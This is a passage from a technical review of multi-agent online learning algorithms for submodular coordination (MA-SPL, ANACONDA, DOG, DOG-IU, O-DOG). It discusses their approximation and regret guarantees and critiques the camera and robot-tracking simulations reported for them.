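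In a 25-second version of the tracking test, MA-SPL collected more value than OSG, MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA. The better ratio, to which Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this result, can't explain the advantage over MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA. Only the strategy that brings an agent closest to a target matters for that target, so with 30 targets and 480 strategies, at least 450 strategies add nothing once all the others are present (barring ties). The curvature is therefore 1, and both ratios are 63 per cent. The new representation of the agents' choices may have helped, but the test doesn't isolate its effect.

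For objectives that aren't submodular, MA-SPL requires α or the other two ratios as input, and computing them exactly can take exponential time. A second algorithm, MA-MPL, has the same guarantees for these objectives without requiring the ratios. In every step, it builds up each agent's probabilities in many small increments, using a separate learner for each increment, and the agents exchange messages after each one. The regret bound requires the number of exchanges per step to grow with √T and the number of random samples per increment to grow with T.

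Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested both algorithms on an objective that measured how much the agents' distance readings would reduce the error in the estimated positions of 30 drifting targets. They didn't know α, so they ran MA-SPL with ten values from 0.1 to 1, of which 0.1 worked best and 1 worst. MA-MPL, with 15 exchanges per step and ten samples per increment, did better than MA-SPL with any of these values. Both beat random choice, the only other method tested. The test left out OSG and MA-OSMA, which could have run on the same task even though their guarantees don't cover it.

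## 2024 to 2026: learning at the same time over sparse and delayed networks

In OSG and BSG, a message has to pass down the whole team before the next step can begin. MA-OSMA removes this chain, but its agents have to exchange probabilities for every strategy in the team over a connected network. From 2024, Vasileios Tzoumas's group at the University of Michigan developed a simpler design in which all agents act at once and then receive messages from some of the others, each describing one agent's choice. Each agent calculates how much its own strategy added to those choices and gives this marginal gain to its learner as a reward.

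In the earlier two-camera example, camera 1 can view either 101 square metres or a separate 100, and camera 2 can view only 100 of the 101. If camera 1 comes first in OSG's order, its rewards never take camera 2 into account, so it learns to view the larger area and the team's total stays at 101 square metres. If both cameras act at once and then receive each other's choices, camera 1's reward is 1 for the larger area and 100 for the smaller one, so it learns to view the smaller one and the total rises to 200.

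The guarantee follows from Vetta's argument, with learners in place of an equilibrium. At a given step, let eᵢ be the marginal gain of agent i's strategy given the choices it hears. Let ρᵢ be the gain its optimal strategy would have had given the same choices, minus eᵢ. Then

OPT ≤ f(A) + c · Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢ ρᵢ.

Over many steps, the average of ρᵢ is at most the average regret of agent i's learner, which goes to zero. If every agent hears all the others, the gains eᵢ sum to at most f(A), so the team's average value is at least 1/(1 + c) of OPT in the limit. Sequential greedy has the same guarantee, but its agents must choose one after another.

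### Learning whom to listen to

An agent with a slow radio can't listen to everyone in range. In 2024, Xu and Tzoumas published the Alternating Coordination and Network-Design Algorithm (ANACONDA), in which each agent also learns which k agents to listen to. It has one learner for its strategies and one for each of its k links. In every step, each agent does the following:

1. It draws a strategy from its first learner and carries it out.
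2. For each link, it draws a neighbour from that link's learner and receives that neighbour's choice.
3. It computes the marginal gain of its own strategy given all the choices received, and rewards the first learner with it.
4. It rewards each link's learner with the overlap that this neighbour revealed beyond what the neighbours on earlier links had revealed.

Suppose a camera views 100 square metres. Its first neighbour also sees 30 of these, and its second neighbour sees another 20 of them. The links to these neighbours earn rewards of 30 and 20, and the camera's strategy earns the remaining 50. The links are rewarded for overlap, even though the team wants to avoid it, because a camera can only learn to avoid overlap that it receives information about. A neighbour that watches a different street sends it nothing useful.

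In the 2024 version of ANACONDA, an agent could work out afterwards what any of its strategies would have gained. In February 2026, Xu and Tzoumas extended the algorithm to bandit feedback, where an agent learns only the gain from the strategy it chose. The learners that choose an agent's links had bandit feedback from the start, because an agent can't know what information it would have received from the neighbours it ignored.

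Choosing neighbours in this way is itself a submodular problem with a size limit. If f is second-order submodular, each further neighbour reveals less new overlap, so the links' learners together approach at least 63 per cent of the overlap that the best fixed neighbours would reveal. Without this condition, learning can fail, as in the example with two coloured boxes. The reading of whether the colours match has no overlap with either of the other readings alone, so the learner for that agent's first link receives zero reward from either neighbour and can't learn which one to choose.

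### What ANACONDA guarantees

The 2026 paper guarantees that the average value is at least

(1 − c) · OPT + c(1 − c) · λ · V,

minus a regret term. V is the average overlap, summed over all agents, that the best fixed neighbours would have revealed, and λ is the fraction of it that the links' learners can guarantee, between 0.63 and 1. For isolated agents V is zero, so with c = 0.5 the guarantee is 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the 2024 version.

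Listening adds little to this bound. The factor c(1 − c) is at most a quarter, and V shrinks as the agents learn to avoid one another, so the extra term disappears when coordination succeeds. Both terms are zero when c = 1, as in the 2026 camera tests, where each view of a camera lies entirely within the combined views it would have in the two adjacent directions.

A second guarantee, which the team can evaluate after a run, is more useful. Let β be the sum of the expected gains eᵢ over the run, divided by the total value the team achieved. Apart from regret, the team reaches at least 1/(1 + βc) of OPT. If every camera receives messages from all the cameras it overlaps with, β is at most 1 and the guarantee is at least one half. With fewer links, β can rise, but it never exceeds the fractional independence number of the best acyclic information graph that can be formed from the links.

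The regret term is roughly n · √((k²q + m)/T), where q is the largest number of agents in range of any one agent and m is the number of strategies. To bring it below ε, the team needs about n²(k²q + m)/ε² steps. Xu and Tzoumas write ε instead of ε², which doesn't follow from their bound. Regardless of team size, each step takes 2k + 3 evaluations of f and the time to send one strategy over one link. By the same kind of analysis, BSG's total time can grow with n⁴ on two-way networks and n⁵ on one-way networks.

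The factor n² is pessimistic for large teams because ε is the error for the whole team. If OPT grows in proportion to n, the tolerable ε does too, and the n² cancels.

### Cameras that choose their neighbours

Xu and Tzoumas first tested the choice of neighbours with eight cameras around four street blocks. Two cameras face each other across each block, and each camera can receive information from one other. For six of the eight, the nearest camera is on the next block and its view does not overlap with theirs.

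| Choice of neighbour | Average coverage over 3,000 steps | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 56.5% | 71.1% |
| Random at each step | 64.5% | 72.6% |
| Learned | 71.9% | 77.3% |

Eight non-overlapping views would cover 78.5 per cent, so the learned network came close to the maximum. The cameras took about 1,000 steps to find the right neighbours and 1,800 to settle on directions. This layout was unusually unfavourable to the nearest-neighbour rule. With 20 cameras in random positions, learned neighbours matched or beat the two simple rules. The advantage was largest at intermediate densities, because no neighbour provides much useful information in sparse layouts and almost any neighbour does in dense ones.

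A second set of tests used 50 cameras in random positions. Without delays, ANACONDA eventually covered more than both sequential greedy and BSG, unless the cameras had very few neighbours or a very short range. Xu and Tzoumas suggest that information spread better because the cameras changed neighbours. A simpler explanation is that ANACONDA's cameras revised their choices for 4,000 steps, while sequential greedy chose once and BSG kept a fixed order.

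With delays, the team had 300 seconds, and sending a strategy took 0.03 seconds. The table gives average coverage for three values of the time needed to evaluate f once.

| Method | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 0.09 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSG | 42.2% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| ANACONDA, no neighbours | 47.3% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| ANACONDA, one neighbour | 58.3% | 56.1% | 52.2% |
| ANACONDA, three neighbours | 59.1% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
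| ANACONDA, five neighbours | 59.1% | 55.7% | 50.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first neighbour. When evaluations are slow, adding more neighbours lowers the average, because a camera with five neighbours completes only 250 steps in the time a camera with one completes 625. BSG had too few steps to learn anything, and it covered 42 per cent, roughly the same as cameras pointed at random.

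Xu and Tzoumas also increased the team from 10 to 50 cameras at constant density. ANACONDA completed 2,142 steps in 300 seconds at every size, while the number of steps BSG completed fell from 493 to 15. ANACONDA's convergence time only doubled, from about 100 to 200 seconds, which fits the argument that the factor n² can cancel.

### Distributed Online Greedy

ANACONDA's agents never hear from anyone beyond a direct link. Xu and Tzoumas (2026), in *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays*, let agents relay choices but don't make them wait for the relays. In their Distributed Online Greedy (DOG) algorithm, each agent does the following at step t:

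1. It draws a strategy from its current weights, carries it out and sends it to its neighbours, along with the choices it is relaying.
2. It receives the last of the choices that other agents made at step t − d, where d is the number of links between it and the furthest agent it can hear.
3. It computes the marginal gain that its own strategy had at step t − d, given those choices.
4. It turns this gain into estimated rewards for all its strategies, as in BSG, and updates its current weights.

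The agent therefore keeps acting while it learns from a situation d steps old. For the average over all steps, the guarantee is

(OPT − c · Σᵢ coinᵢ) / (1 + c),

minus regret. OPT is now the average value of the best fixed joint choice, and coinᵢ is the centralisation of information from the analysis of RAG, the part of an agent's value that agents it can't hear also provide. On a strongly connected network, where a message from any agent can reach every other, all these terms are zero and the guarantee is 1/(1 + c). If the network falls into separate parts, only overlap between the parts counts.

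Delay has a small effect on the number of steps needed, because average regret grows with √((m + d)/T), where the delay d is added to the number of strategies m rather than multiplied by it. For an agent with 16 strategies, a delay of nine steps raises the regret bound by only 25 per cent.

Delay also makes each step longer, because the links carry relayed choices as well as new ones. Xu and Tzoumas estimate this communication time as d times the time to send one strategy. The estimate is right for a line but too low for a star of 100 agents, where d is 2 but the link from the hub to each outer agent carries 99 choices per step.

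DOG's advantage over BSG depends on the network. For n agents on a two-way line, d is n − 1. The length of each step grows in proportion to n and the number of steps grows with n³, so DOG's total time grows with n⁴, as BSG's does. The advantage is larger where paths are short or links are one-way.

Limiting how far choices travel would shorten the delay. If 100 cameras stand in a row and only those at most two places apart have overlapping views, relaying each choice over two links is enough to make every coinᵢ zero, and d falls from 99 to 2. Xu and Tzoumas plan to let agents adjust this limit themselves. Their paper on DOG contains only theory, but a later paper tested the algorithm as a baseline.

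### When some links are slower than others

In DOG, an agent learns nothing about a step until the last choice has arrived. On real radios, delays vary between links and over time, so one slow neighbour can hold up the information from all the others. *Asynchronous Distributed Bandit Submodular Maximization under Heterogeneous Communication Delays* (Sharma, Xu and Tzoumas, 2026) presents DOG-IU, for "intermediate updates", which lets the agent learn from a guess first and correct it later. DOG-IU uses only direct links.

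Suppose a camera took a strategy that had probability 0.25. It hasn't heard from one neighbour, so it assumes this neighbour repeated its last known choice and calculates a provisional reward of 0.6. As in BSG, the estimate for this strategy is 1 − (1 − 0.6)/0.25 = −0.6, and the camera updates its weights at once. When the missing choice arrives, the camera calculates the true reward, 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.2. It then adds the difference between the two estimates, 0.8, to what it has already counted. This removes the wrong guess's effect on the weights, although the guess may have affected the choices made in the meantime.

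The regret bound depends on how accurate the estimated rewards are. Let E be the largest average accumulated error in the estimated rewards of any strategy. Average regret grows with √(m(1 + E/4)/T), and E can be as large as md. The table compares the factor that multiplies 1/√T for an agent with eight strategies, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Longest delay | DOG | DOG-IU, perfect guesses | DOG-IU, worst guesses |
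|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 steps | 4.2 | 2.8 | 13.0 |
| 30 steps | 6.2 | 2.8 | 22.1 |

The published proof of this bound has a gap. The proof compares the agent with a hypothetical learner that has no delay, and applies the standard regret bound to that learner. That regret bound requires reward estimates that use the hypothetical learner's own probabilities, but the estimates in the proof use the real agent's probabilities, which may be much smaller for some strategies.

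Sharma and colleagues also consider agents whose clocks disagree, so that they act up to a time ρ apart in the same step. This adds a penalty proportional to n and to the largest change in a strategy's gain that such a shift can cause. Running more steps doesn't reduce it. If the gain changes smoothly with time, synchronising the clocks more closely shrinks the penalty towards zero. But if f counts targets, a target crossing the edge of a camera's view changes a gain by one, however small the shift. For 16 cameras the penalty is then at least 48 targets, so the theorem guarantees nothing if there are 80 targets in total.

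In practice the effect was much smaller. The first simulation had 16 cameras on a grid, 80 targets in moving clusters, and delays drawn at random for each link and step. DOG-IU's cameras acted up to 0.3 of a step apart, while DOG's were synchronised. The two algorithms did equally well with delays of at most one step. With delays of up to 20 or 30 steps, DOG hardly learned, and DOG-IU covered three to five more targets, an advantage of about 20 per cent. When delays range from 0 to 30 steps, a camera with four neighbours waits about 24 steps on average for the slowest of the four, and the clusters changed direction every 30 steps.

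The size of the advantage depends on the settings. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the theoretical learning rate by 14 so that both algorithms could keep up with the targets, and they note that this favours DOG-IU. The regret bounds don't explain the result, because they compare the team with a fixed joint choice, which is of little use when the clusters wander.

In a second simulation, the reward measured information about 72 targets instead of counting targets. DOG-IU's reward stayed almost constant as delays grew and was up to 15 per cent higher than DOG's. Part of this advantage may come from better target estimates, because DOG also waited for all the neighbours' measurements before adding any to its estimates, while DOG-IU added each one as it arrived. Clock differences lowered the reward almost in proportion to ρ.

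### Acting on forecasts

Learning from the past is slow when targets keep changing course, but a robot can often predict a target's position a fraction of a second ahead. The forecast-based algorithm mentioned earlier, Sharma and colleagues' Optimistic Distributed Online Greedy (O-DOG), dates from October 2026.

Suppose a robot has equal weights for left and right, a learning rate of 2, and forecast rewards of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. It multiplies copies of the weights by e^1.8 and e^0.2 and goes left with 83 per cent probability. If the target turns right, the robot discards the copies and updates the original weights with the true rewards.

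OSG's regret bound grows with √(nT(Δ + n)), where Δ counts changes in the agents' optimal strategies. O-DOG's bound replaces nT with D, the sum over all agents and steps of the squared largest error in the forecast rewards. D can't exceed nT, so bad forecasts worsen the bound by at most constant and logarithmic factors. If every forecast is off by 0.1, D is nT/100 and the bound falls to a tenth.

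When the optimal strategies change at every step, however, the average regret vanishes only if the prediction errors shrink over time. This is hard to achieve because each agent must predict its marginal gain, which also depends on the strategies its teammates will draw at random. Even an agent that knew the targets' motion perfectly would make errors until its teammates settled on their strategies.

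Ignoring the regret term, O-DOG guarantees 1 − c of the changing optimum when no agents communicate, and 1/(1 + c) when the network is strongly connected. These values are 50 and 67 per cent for c = 0.5, and 0 and 50 per cent for c = 1. On networks in between, the guarantee has the same form as DOG's. Unlike DOG, O-DOG assumes that all relayed choices arrive within the step, so the higher guarantee requires longer steps on a large network.

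### Tracking with 20 and 50 robots

Sharma and colleagues tested O-DOG with 20 robots and 16 targets, and with 50 robots and 40 targets in a larger arena of similar density. Half of the targets moved at random, a quarter followed paths with a few turns, and a quarter fled when a robot came within 20 metres. Each robot chose among 31 combinations of speed and turning rate, and predicted the targets' motion by assuming they would keep turning at the same rate. With O-DOG, each robot exchanged choices only with its nearest teammates.

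The table gives the average distance from a target to the nearest robot over 20 runs, with radios at 0.25 megabits per second.

| Method | 20 robots | 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| OSG | 63.5 m | 59.9 m |
| OSG with the same kind of forecasts | 30.9 m | 43.4 m |
| O-DOG, five teammates | 22.5 m | 26.3 m |
| O-DOG, ten teammates | 16.6 m | 19.1 m |

O-DOG's previously mentioned leads of 27 and 39 per cent over the sequential method with forecasts are for five teammates. The sequential method could decide only every 1.2 seconds with 20 robots and every 3.4 seconds with 50, while O-DOG decided every 0.3 seconds. Deciding less often also means forecasting further ahead.

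Sharma and colleagues report that O-DOG needed about half as many messages. This is true per decision for 20 robots (100 messages instead of 190), but for 50 robots it needed only about a fifth as many (250 instead of 1,225). However, O-DOG decides so much more often that it sends more than twice as many messages per second in both cases. Its advantage is that robots can send them at the same time.

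The decision times depend mainly on an assumed latency of 50 milliseconds per message, which comes from measurements of slow Zigbee radios. Sharma and colleagues used the same figure for radios at 100 megabits per second, so faster radios hardly helped the sequential method. With a latency of 5 milliseconds, 20 robots could complete the chain in about a tenth of a second.

O-DOG's advantage comes from more than speed. With ten or more teammates, it still tracked up to 34 per cent closer than a sequential method that had no communication limits. As with the two cameras, robots early in a fixed order never take account of those behind them. Robots needed to hear from their teammates, since those that used forecasts alone did worse than plain OSG.

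The tests leave out robots that plan using the forecasts without learning, for example with RAG, so they don't show how much learning adds when forecasts are available.

### What an agent has to observe

The algorithms differ in how much an agent must know after acting. O-DOG and the 2024 version of ANACONDA need full feedback. This was possible in the tracking test because every robot could see every target, and 100 bytes per message were enough.

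DOG, DOG-IU and the later ANACONDA need only the gain of the strategy an agent took, but calculating even this requires knowing what the agent's neighbours saw. Two cameras that view the same area must exchange observations to tell whether they counted the same targets. The ANACONDA tests allowed 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to send a strategy, enough for less than a kilobyte at 0.25 megabits per second. At that rate, each 25-kilobyte picture in the road-coverage test of RAG would take 0.8 seconds to send. These algorithms have been tested only in simulation, so the results depend on such assumptions about radios and sensors.

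All four algorithms also rely on second-order submodularity for at least some of their guarantees on partly connected networks. Mutual information doesn't always have this property, but Sharma and colleagues prove it for a useful case, in which all measurements of a target at a given moment provide the same kind of information and differ only in precision. Each target's contribution then depends only on the sum of the precisions. In the earlier example of equally noisy readings, successive readings add 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21 bits. The gains fall by 0.21 and then by 0.08, and the property requires this slowing decline. The objective in the O-DOG test has the same structure, so it also has the property. The proof doesn't cover sensors that measure only distance, because two such sensors in different places provide information about different directions.
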